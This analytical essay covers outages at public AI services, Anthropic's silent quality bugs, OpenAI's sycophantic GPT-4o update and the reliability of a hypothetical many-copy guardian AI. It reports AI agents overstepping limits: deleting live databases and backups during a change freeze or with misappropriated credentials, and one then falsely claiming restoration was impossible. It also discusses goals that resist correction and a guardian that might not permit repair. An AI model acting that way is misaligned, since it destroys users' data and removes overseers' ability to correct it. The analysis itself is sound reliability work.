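How much proof would reduce outages depends on what else causes them. Gunawi and colleagues found that bugs contributed to 21% of the cloud outages with a stated cause, so preventing all of these by proof would have left 79%, although some outages listed under upgrades may also have involved faulty code. Software accounted for a much larger share of outages in Tandem's 1990 census. Proof is therefore most useful to owners who already have redundant hardware and make few mistakes in running it. Their programs also change less often, so they need fewer new proofs, since each proof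 applies to only one version of a program.

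## Failures of AI services and of AI agents acting as operators

Companies that offer AI models run many identical copies of each model across many servers. Their incident records are therefore evidence of how large sets of identical copies fail, including when the copies keep running but give bad answers. AI models have also begun to do operators' work, such as changing settings and installing software, and some have made the kinds of mistakes human operators make.

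### Outages at public AI services

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted on their status pages up to August 2024. An incident is any operational problem a company reported, even if it did not lead to an outage. The table shows the five most widely used of the eight services.

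| Service | Mean time between incidents | Median time to resolve | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.0 days | 1.3 hours | 99.66% |
| OpenAI's interface for other programs | 5.6 days | 1.2 hours | 99.82% |
| Claude | 4.8 days | 0.9 hours | 99.84% |
| Anthropic's interface for other programs | 5.2 days | 0.8 hours | 99.92% |
| Character.AI | 8.7 days | 1.0 hours | 99.59% |

ChatGPT's 99.66% availability corresponds to about 30 hours of downtime a year, while AT&T allowed its telephone switches three minutes. The 99.66% figure is generous because it follows the industry practice of counting a minute in which only some users lose service as 0.3 minutes of downtime. Counting those minutes in full gives 99.36%, or about 56 hours a year. The companies explained the cause afterwards in only 6% of the reports, so Chu and colleagues could learn little about why the services failed.

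Services run by the same company often failed together. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while 58% of OpenAI's affected only one of its four. Chu and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's services were less well isolated from one another.

They saw no correlation between different companies' outages and suggested using one company's service as a backup for another's. Their counts leave some room for doubt, because ChatGPT had outages on seven of the 29 days when Claude did. ChatGPT had outages on 11% of all days, so chance would have produced about three such coincidences, or four to five if all outages fell on weekdays, when both services fail more often. The excess is small enough to be chance. Someone who switched from Claude to ChatGPT would have found no ChatGPT outage on 22 of the 29 days. Notebookcheck (2026) adds that a second subscription helps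 only if the two services "stand on different legs", since companies can rent servers from the same cloud provider.

Disruptions appear to have become more common since then. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the measurement company Ookla counted six days of serious disruption at four AI services in early 2025 and 51 in early 2026, 39 of them at Claude. Ookla counted a day if users reported more than ten times the service's median number of problems. If it used one median for the whole period, user growth alone would push more of the later days over the threshold.

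### Causes inside Microsoft's AI services

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for business customers and keeps detailed incident records. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied the records from June 2020 to February 2024. They determined the main cause of each incident in a set of serious ones, whose number Microsoft kept confidential.

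| Cause | Share of serious incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out chips | 27% |
| Configuration | 25% |
| Bugs in program code | 22% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14% |
| Operating errors, such as expired credentials | 13% |

Configuration and operating errors together make up 37%, close to the 42% for administration in Gray's 1985 table. The categories don't match exactly, but new technology has evidently not made such errors rare.

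AI incidents took 1.7 times as long to bring under control as incidents in Microsoft's other services, partly because automatic monitors missed more of them. People reported 38% of the AI incidents, compared with 14% in the other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so their monitoring may since have improved. In 14.5% of the serious incidents, the model ran normally but its output was poor, or a content filter blocked harmless text or let harmful text through. For example, faulty chips sometimes made a model produce gibberish.

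*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later study from Microsoft, covers 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025. It traces 60% of them to the inference engine, the software that runs a model on the chips. Most of these involved requests that took too long or servers that ran out of memory or other resources. The study classifies only 4% of incidents as "operational failures", but it lists wrong message headers and wrong deployment templates under other headings. Including those adds about 28 incidents and raises the share to 22%.

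Monitors or other automatic checks detected 74% of these incidents before customers reported them. In 48%, staff only watched until the problem passed. The rest could take a long time to resolve, and in May a quarter of all incidents lasted more than 49 hours. Most incidents were well contained, however, and 96% affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model.

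People who run open models on their own machines have similar problems. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyses 705 failures they reported and attributes the main difficulties to configuration, deployment and the surrounding software rather than to flaws in the models.

### Three bugs that made Claude worse without stopping it

For weeks in August and September 2025, Claude gave some users worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three separate bugs that overlapped.

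1. **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users received poor answers again and again. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September.
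2. **Stray characters.** On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious errors in program code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
3. **Missing words.** A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is and then picks one. New code for this step, installed on 25 or 26 August, triggered an old bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable word sometimes dropped out of the choice. Engineers reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

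The third bug had been present for months, hidden by a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared intermittently, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. In Gray's terms it was a Heisenbug, but it corrupted the output instead of causing a crash.

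About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. None of this was an outage in the usual sense. Fail-fast design did not help because the servers detected no error, so no copy stopped and no other copy took over. A server can detect a missing file or an impossible address, but not a mediocre answer.

*FailureAtlas* (2026) calls such failures "silent" because the server reports success and passes every health check. They are probably undercounted in incident records for the same reason, and availability figures calculated from downtime exclude them.

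### Why the tests did not catch the bugs

Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Different bugs affected different models and platforms, so the reports contradicted one another. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic tested new versions with standard sets of questions and released them to small groups first, but the tests were too noisy, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

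Random variation in a test score can be larger than the effect of a bug. Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 780. Chance often produces a gap of about 20, so the totals alone don't show whether the new version is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the two versions question by question. If the new version fails 25 questions that the old one got right and correctly answers only five that the old one got wrong, that is clear evidence of a fault, because chance would produce so lopsided a result about once in 3,000 comparisons.

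Even a better test, run on a correctly configured test server, would not have revealed that Anthropic was sending real requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic therefore decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

The test must also measure the quality that has declined. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a case in which a system's accuracy stayed between 86 and 88% while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

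A second implementation can help to find a suspected silent fault. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs the same model in the suspect software and in software known to be correct, then compares the intermediate results to see where they diverge. The tool identified the cause at the first attempt in 80% of a set of real cases, and also diagnosed four errors that the developers had not known about.

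### A faulty model on healthy servers

A comparison of this kind would not have caught the fault in OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The servers were running the new model correctly, so every copy gave the same kind of flattering answers. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. It later acknowledged that training on users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

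The staged release could not protect users because the faulty version scored better on the early measurements. More copies or a longer trial with the same measurements would not have helped. OpenAI could recover quickly because it still had the previous model. Anthropic's first bug lasted a month, ten times as long as OpenAI's fault, because a fault that makes a few answers slightly worse is much harder to notice than one that changes the manner of every answer.

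### Do AI agents remove operator error?

Operators' mistakes have been a leading cause of outages since the 1980s, and AI agents, which can run commands and change files by themselves, can make the same kind of mistake. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases in which they did. A company that gives operators' work to agents in the hope of preventing outages may therefore still have them.

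| Case | What the agent did | What saved the data |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of Replit, July 2025 | Deleted the live database during a declared freeze on changes, then said that nobody could restore it | Replit's own restore function |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Ran a "destroy" command using an out-of-date record of the system, which also deleted the automatic backups | A copy that Amazon's support staff held |
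| PocketOS, April 2026 | Found a password-like token with excessive rights in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database and the backups stored with it | The hosting company's separate backups |

The agents' instructions did not prevent the deletions. In each case the data survived because there was a copy the agent could not reach. The hosting company in the third case now delays deletions, which protects equally well against mistakes by agents and by people.

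Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage in the most prominent case. According to a Financial Times report summarized by The Standard, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a customer system in December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access rights, and said that any tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the event affected only a cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder also reports Amazon's view that the involvement of AI was a coincidence.

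The two accounts can both be true. If the newspaper is right about the deletion, the outage depended both on the agent choosing a drastic solution and on permissions that allowed it. GeekWire noted that the original article had already included Amazon's defence.

A second dispute concerns Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) reported four serious incidents in a single week of March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quoted an internal briefing note that mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon told Fortune that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to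 Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said the AI-related incident happened because an engineer had acted on inaccurate guidance.

These cases show that agents can cause outages, but they can't show whether agents are more error-prone than people. Amazon has said it saw no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed since 2022, and it separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of changes agents made without trouble, which no public source records.

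AI agents might not reduce outages even if they make fewer mistakes per change than people do, because they may make more changes. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year and one in 500 causes an outage, which is two outages a year. If agents make half as many mistakes per change but carry out 5,000 changes, they cause five. Copies of one model are also likely to misread a situation in the same way, so a second copy may miss a mistake that a human colleague might have noticed.

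### AI as a diagnostician

The evidence that AI helps during an incident is stronger for finding causes than for making decisions. Ranganathan and colleagues report that AI tools at Microsoft helped staff sort incidents and reduced manual work, though people still had to decide what to do in most cases. They do not say how much time the tools saved. An earlier Microsoft tool, described in *Assess and Summarize* (2023), estimates how far an outage has spread and writes a summary for engineers. It outperformed the alternatives in trials on 18 cloud systems.

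Benchmarks may overstate how well a model would do in a live outage. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 public incident reports from five services. Models receive an incident's title and summary, plus its impact if the company reported it, and must infer the cause or the remedy. Companies normally complete these summaries after their engineers have understood the problem, so the models start with clearer information than the engineers had during the outage.

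Much of the delay in these incidents came before anyone knew something was wrong, or after diagnosis while staff prepared a fix, so faster diagnosis would not have shortened it.

### Faster patching and the outages of November 2026

AI models have recently found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. Companies must fix these flaws before attackers exploit them, so they install more patches and have less time to test each one. After a cluster of outages in November 2026, several commentators blamed this rush. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks. Clayton said the authorities believed the disruptions occurred because companies were patching on a "much larger scale" than before.

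The organizations themselves have published less support for this explanation. The table combines the causes given by Deutscher and by Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, with details of the Microsoft, Workday and aviation outages from their earlier incident reports.

| Organization | Stated cause | Known link to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A defect that appeared under heavy traffic | A change made in July |
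| Workday, 13 November | A recovery site wrote to live databases | None stated |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | Overloaded routers | Possibly a newly installed router |
| United Airlines, 16 November | None stated | None stated |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in the bank's own systems | None stated |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | The update |
| National Security Agency, 17 November | An unspecified technical problem | None stated |

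Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Vulnageddon' Arrives*, claims that most of the outages involved an upgrade or fix that went wrong. The stated causes support this for Microsoft and Apple, and perhaps for the aviation regulator. None of the seven organizations has publicly blamed a security patch, let alone one for a flaw that AI had found. Microsoft's change was a fix, but it had been rolled out gradually and used for months before the outage, so haste is a poor explanation. Kerravala concludes that the outages were unrelated as far as anyone can tell. Clayton may have had information that the companies did not publish.

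The cluster itself is weak evidence of a common cause. The Uptime Institute found 122 outages in public reports in 2025, an average of two every six days. If outages are independent, a given six-day period has about a 1 in 220 chance of containing seven or more, which works out to about once every three and a half years. News organizations also look harder for outages after a large one, so the list may include smaller failures that they would normally ignore.

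*Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) predicts many similar failures as companies hurry to patch newly discovered flaws. This general argument is more plausible than its application to that week, since changes have caused a large share of outages in most of the studies since 1985. If security patches now cause 10% of outages and companies install three times as many with the same risk per patch, total outages will rise by 20%. The rise will be larger if hurried patches are riskier, and smaller if companies combine several patches into one tested release.

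Gray's advice to postpone most fixes does not apply to a security flaw that attackers can find and trigger on purpose. Determining whether faster patching is causing more outages would require companies to publish how many patches they install, how long they test each one, and how many outages follow.

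## What the record implies for a guardian AI run as many copies

A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI meant to protect humanity from catastrophe for a very long time, perhaps millions of years. It is unrelated to Tandem's GUARDIAN operating system. Its advocates argue that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that people cannot watch the whole world or react fast enough to stop them all. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed an early version that would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a great many robots. It would hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, whereas other proposals set no end date.

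The designers of a guardian AI would want it to survive anything that could destroy a single machine, and the obvious way to do that is to run many copies in different places. One argument for this is about whether the copies survive, and another is about whether they keep their goals.

### Two arguments for copying

Anything with a fixed yearly chance of destruction will almost certainly be destroyed eventually, and keeping a fixed number of copies only delays this. If each copy has a chance μ of being destroyed in a given year, and the copies are independent, the chance of losing all N in the same year is μ^N. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that the chance of surviving forever can stay above zero even if the number of copies grows only logarithmically with time, provided it grows fast enough.

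Suppose μ is 10%, and the owner starts with two copies and adds one each time the system's age doubles. The chance of losing every copy is 1% in the first year, 0.1% in each of the next two years, and 0.01% in each of the four years after that. Over all future years the risks add up to 1.25%, so the system has nearly a 99% chance of lasting forever. After a million years it needs only 21 copies. But if the owner adds a copy only each time the age grows tenfold, the yearly risks shrink too slowly and the system is certain to fail eventually.

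The proof assumes that the owner replaces lost copies quickly and that the copies fail independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong call "a very hard problem" in practice. Some dependence does little harm. If half of the copies always fail together and the others fail independently, about twice as many copies are needed to restore the original level of risk. If 99% fail together, it takes about a hundred times as many, and if all of them do, no number is enough. Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that affect all copies identically to dominate in reality, and say that beyond a certain point further copies bring no advantage.

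The other argument is about goals, since a surviving copy is useless as a guardian if its goals have changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Their argument relies partly on digital error correction, in which the institution stores its goals as data in several places, compares the copies regularly, and overwrites any that differ from the majority. Karnofsky used the same idea in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* to explain how a largely digital society might stay unchanged for billions of years, though he considered this a weak point in his larger argument.

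Error correction is very effective against random damage. Suppose the goals take up a billion bits, and each bit has a one in a trillion chance of flipping on any day. A single copy will contain an error after about three years. With three copies compared daily, the chance that the same bit flips in two copies on the same day is about one in a million over a million years.

This calculation also assumes that errors in the copies are independent and that the stored goals were right to begin with. If a faulty update changes every copy, or the designers wrote down the wrong goals, error correction preserves the mistake. The AI's goals must also be separate from the parts of it that learn. If they are spread through the whole system, as they probably would be in an AI built like today's language models, learning could alter them without damaging any file. And the institution must be strong enough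 to defend itself against outside threats.

Even undamaged data can lose their meaning. Baker, Shah and colleagues warned in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that the bits of an old file may still be readable after the software that interprets them has become obsolete. An instruction to protect human life also depends on the program that interprets it, and a later version may interpret the same words differently.

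### The failure rate that extra copies cannot reduce

Reliability engineers usually allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines β as the fraction of one copy's failures that come from a cause shared by all copies. If each copy fails at a rate λ, shared causes strike at a rate βλ, so

System failure rate ≥ βλ

however many copies there are. If each copy fails once a year and β is 1%, the whole system fails at least once a century on average. The table assumes that each repair takes a day and that the system fails only when all copies are down.

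| Copies | Mean time to system failure, no shared causes | Mean time to system failure, β = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 183 years | 65 years |
| 3 | 44,000 years | 99.8 years |
| 10 | More than 10²² years | 100 years |

The third copy adds 35 years to the time between system failures, but the next seven together add less than three months. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) concludes that adding more than two or three identical units usually improves reliability very little. Jones estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of failures, which in this example would mean a system failure every decade.

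To keep the total risk of a shared failure at 1% over a million years, a guardian would need a shared failure rate βλ of no more than about one in 100 million per year. If each copy still failed once a year, β would also have to be no more than about one in 100 million. The value in the table is a million times higher, which would give the guardian one shared failure per century, or about 10,000 in a million years.

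These inputs are only illustrative, but Tandem's rates can't replace them, because those rates describe human-written programs from decades ago, computers that technicians repaired, and outages that customers chose to report. Even for Tandem, β is uncertain. In Lee and Iyer's data, 24 of 169 software failures (14%) also stopped the failed program's backup, but their allowance for unreported failures would lower this to about 3%. Rausand describes an international safety standard whose checklist of about 40 questions gives β values from 0.5% to 5% for the controllers in industrial safety systems. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the model to software but found too little operational data to estimate its parameters.

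Because β is a ratio, it can mislead in the same way as the percentages in outage studies. If better hardware removes nine tenths of the independent failures in the example, β rises from 1% to about 9%, even though the system still fails once a century. A designer should track βλ rather than β.

The model is also crude. It assumes that every cause disables either one copy or all of them, which makes it too pessimistic about large sets of copies. About half of Tandem's multiple halts left other processors running. But the model also leaves out chain reactions like the one among Microsoft's gateway servers, and it assumes that adding copies creates no new shared causes. Tandem's backups and AWS's three updaters had faults that a single copy would have avoided. Past a certain number, more copies could make a system less reliable.

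### What the copies would have in common

Rausand advises engineers to find shared causes of failure by looking for similarities between the copies, such as the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. Spreading copies of a guardian over several continents, or several planets, removes only the shared location. All the main causes in the outage record have plausible counterparts in a guardian.

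| What the copies share | An earlier outage | A possible counterpart in a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Google's policy with blank fields crashed the same program in every region | A rare observation crashes every copy that analyses it |
| Settings or values | One wrong configuration file misdirected every front-end machine that read it | All copies follow a badly worded goal |
| Updates | Microsoft's change of July 2026 failed in November | An improvement passes every test and fails centuries later |
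| Maintenance | An operator wiped the last good copy of a database | A copy misdiagnoses healthy copies as faulty and replaces them |
| Recovery logic | AT&T's recovering switches stopped their neighbours | A copy that has just restarted sends the others messages that stop them |

Maintenance would change the most. The companies in the record had human operators, who were separate from the machines and differed from one another. In a guardian that maintains itself, the copies do the operators' work, so a maintenance mistake becomes one more fault in the shared code, and the other copies are unlikely to notice it.

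Baker and colleagues pointed out that if a single administration controls all the copies of some data, a single human error can damage them all. A guardian AI that maintains itself is such an administration. It would have no equivalent of the separate backups that allowed databases deleted by AI agents to be restored, unless its designers had put a copy beyond its reach.

A guardian AI's most important abilities might also be the ones it uses least. Suppose it needs a defence against a rare catastrophe once in 10,000 years, and a fault disables that defence once in 1,000 years on average. Without tests, the defence will almost certainly be broken when the catastrophe comes. A yearly test that reveals the fault, followed by prompt repair, reduces the chance that the defence is broken to about one in 2,000. Baker and colleagues recommend finding hidden faults quickly, automating their repair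 and making the copies more independent. But a realistic test of a defence powerful enough to stop a catastrophe could be dangerous.

### Which faults a restart would cure

A restart usually cures Heisenbugs, gradual memory leaks and damage to temporary data, but it doesn't cure a Bohrbug if the trigger, such as Google's policy with blank fields, is still there. Going back to an earlier version of the program can cure a fault that came with an update, if somebody has kept that version and it works with the current data.

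A restart does not cure an error in the AI's goals, because the restarted copy loads the same goals. No other copy takes over either, since every copy is running as designed and passes its health checks. OpenAI's flattering model was a mild example of this. Restoring an earlier version helps only if an update introduced the error, not if it was in the original design.

Error correction makes a mistake in the goals harder to repair when all the copies share it. If somebody corrects the goals in one copy out of five, the next comparison treats the correction as damage and restores the error. To make the change last, they would have to alter at least three copies before the comparison, as an attacker would. An authorized way to change all five would solve this problem, but it would also be a shared cause of failure, because anyone who misused it could reach every copy. Designers therefore have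 to choose how much protection against tampering to give up to be able to correct their own mistakes.

Goertzel proposed giving the AI Nanny a strong inhibition against changing its goals and a mandate to listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misinterpreting those goals. He conceded that it might misinterpret this mandate too, and called the problem "tough" and "without a perfect solution". But he argued that the risks of having no such AI might be worse.

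A long trial would not reliably reveal a bad goal. If the flaw matters only in a situation that arises once in a thousand years, a century-long trial has about a 10% chance of including it, but a guardian running for a million years would meet it about a thousand times.

### Repair from outside

The analogy with commercial computers is too optimistic about recovery. Nearly all the outages in the record were brief, and people outside the failed system, such as AT&T's and AWS's engineers, ended the large ones. A guardian might have nobody outside it who understood it well enough to repair it, or it might not let anyone try. The record is also selective, because outage studies describe services that came back.

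The fraction of shared failures that are permanent therefore matters at least as much as how often they happen. At one shared failure per century, a guardian would have 10,000 in a million years. To keep the total risk of permanent loss at 1%, no more than one in a million of those failures could be permanent.

Temporary failures are dangerous too. If each lasted a day, they would leave humanity unprotected for a total of 27 years. If catastrophes that only the guardian can prevent threatened at random, once a century on average, the chance of at least one threat falling within an outage would be about 24%. A hostile group would wait for an outage or try to cause one, rather than act at random.

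One event can both disable a system and stop people from repairing it. Baker and colleagues describe a New York data centre that was destroyed in the attack of 11 September 2001. The system switched correctly to a second data centre across the river, but staff could not get there through the chaos in the streets, and eventually the system could not keep running unattended. Any catastrophe that a guardian AI failed to prevent would probably also harm the people who might restart the AI.

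Repairers could also lose their skills. If the guardian needs them only once in several generations, they will have to practise on something other than real failures. One internet service neglected a broken tape backup because it still had another copy. A civilization that had been safe for 10,000 years would have much stronger reasons to neglect its repairers.

The designers could also store switched-off copies. Jones, in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, distinguishes between a single outside event that disables several units at once and a design defect that makes them fail in the same way, possibly at different times. Stored spares protect against the outside event but not the defect. A spare guardian that held an earlier version would lack the faults introduced by later updates, but it would also lack their fixes, and somebody would have to notice the failure and switch it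 on.

A shorter term makes the requirements much easier to meet. To keep the total risk to 1% over Goertzel's 200 years, shared failures must occur no more than once in 20,000 years, compared with once in 100 million years for a million-year guardian. The people who built the first guardian could also still have living successors with the same training. But the handover would be a very risky change because it replaces everything at once.

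### What a superintelligence could do better

In other respects the record may be too pessimistic. Humans wrote most of the software it covers, under commercial pressure, and a superintelligence might write far better programs and prove much more about them. AI agents have already helped to verify a small operating system. None of the studies can show how far such improvements could go.

The shared failure rate also doesn't have to stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years because the guardian keeps finding and removing its own faults. The expected number of shared failures over all future time is then 0.14, which gives an 87% chance that none ever happens. If the rate stayed at 1%, the chance of avoiding a shared failure for even the first 500 years would be below 1%. Sandberg and Armstrong similarly found that a single entity without copies has a chance of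 surviving forever if its risk falls fast enough.

Halving the rate every ten years may be hard, even though Google's incidents from planned operations fell much faster under CAPA. Google's engineers had many outages to learn from, while a guardian with one shared failure in 10,000 years would have almost none and would have to find its remaining faults by reasoning and simulation. Direct observation could not confirm the million-year target, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million per year takes about 300 million years without a failure. Simulating 300 million guardians for a year each would be quicker, but it would cover only the situations somebody had thought to simulate.

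A guardian could also test changes for longer than a cloud company can. Microsoft could not spend years testing the fix it rolled out in July 2026, because customers were waiting for it. A guardian could run a new version on one copy for a century before updating the next. But during that time, old and new versions would have to exchange data correctly, which programs at Azure often failed to do. Some changes, such as a defence against a new weapon, also could not wait a century.

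Another option is to make the copies different. Jones recommends different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation, and no shared control or power. In the experiments with separately written programs, shared mistakes removed much of the benefit. A superintelligence might produce more varied designs, but designs from one mind and one statement of goals could still share the same misunderstandings.

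Guardians with separately developed goals would protect better against a bad goal, but someone would have to decide how many must agree before they act. Suppose there are three guardians, each with a 1% chance of having a disastrous goal and a 1% chance of missing a real threat, and that all these failures are independent.

| Rule | Chance of a disastrous act | Chance of missing a threat |
|---|---|---|
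| Any one may act alone | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 3% |

The majority rule is a reasonable compromise here, although its figures would be worse if the guardians shared misunderstandings. It also needs a way to stop an outvoted guardian. If the guardians control their own robots and weapons, a disagreement could turn into a fight, a risk that redundant flight computers don't pose.

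### Freezing the guardian

Changes have caused many outages, and freezing the finished guardian would prevent bad updates. It would also stop gradual changes in its goals, as long as the AI stopped learning too, but it would leave every known fault in place forever. Gray's customers also had to choose between risking a change and living with known faults, but they could wait for the next major release, whereas a frozen guardian would have no later release.

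A long life strengthens the case for fixing known faults. Suppose the guardian has a million years left and each change has a one in a million chance of destroying it. A fix is then worth installing if the fault would otherwise destroy the guardian more often than once in a trillion years. A Tandem customer who expected a new release within a year had far less to gain from each fix.

The same numbers limit how often the guardian can change. One update a year would mean a million updates, and about a 63% chance that at least one would be fatal. To keep the total risk from updates at 1%, the guardian could have only one update per century, or each yearly update would have to be a hundred times safer. Combining many fixes in each update, as Gray advised, would make sense, but a fault that could cause a failure at any time might go unfixed for decades.

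Even if a program were frozen, the conditions it ran under would change. Its hardware would wear out, and Baker and colleagues note that replacement parts can become impossible to buy. New hardware can expose an old defect, like the one that appeared only on Microsoft's larger servers. A frozen guardian would also give its enemies unlimited time to study it, and they could use any security flaw they found against every copy for as long as the guardian existed.

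A compromise is to freeze only the goals and let everything else improve. This allows better defences and new hardware, and error correction can protect the goals from change. The designers would then have to make sure that each new version interpreted the goals as they had intended, including any written long after their deaths.
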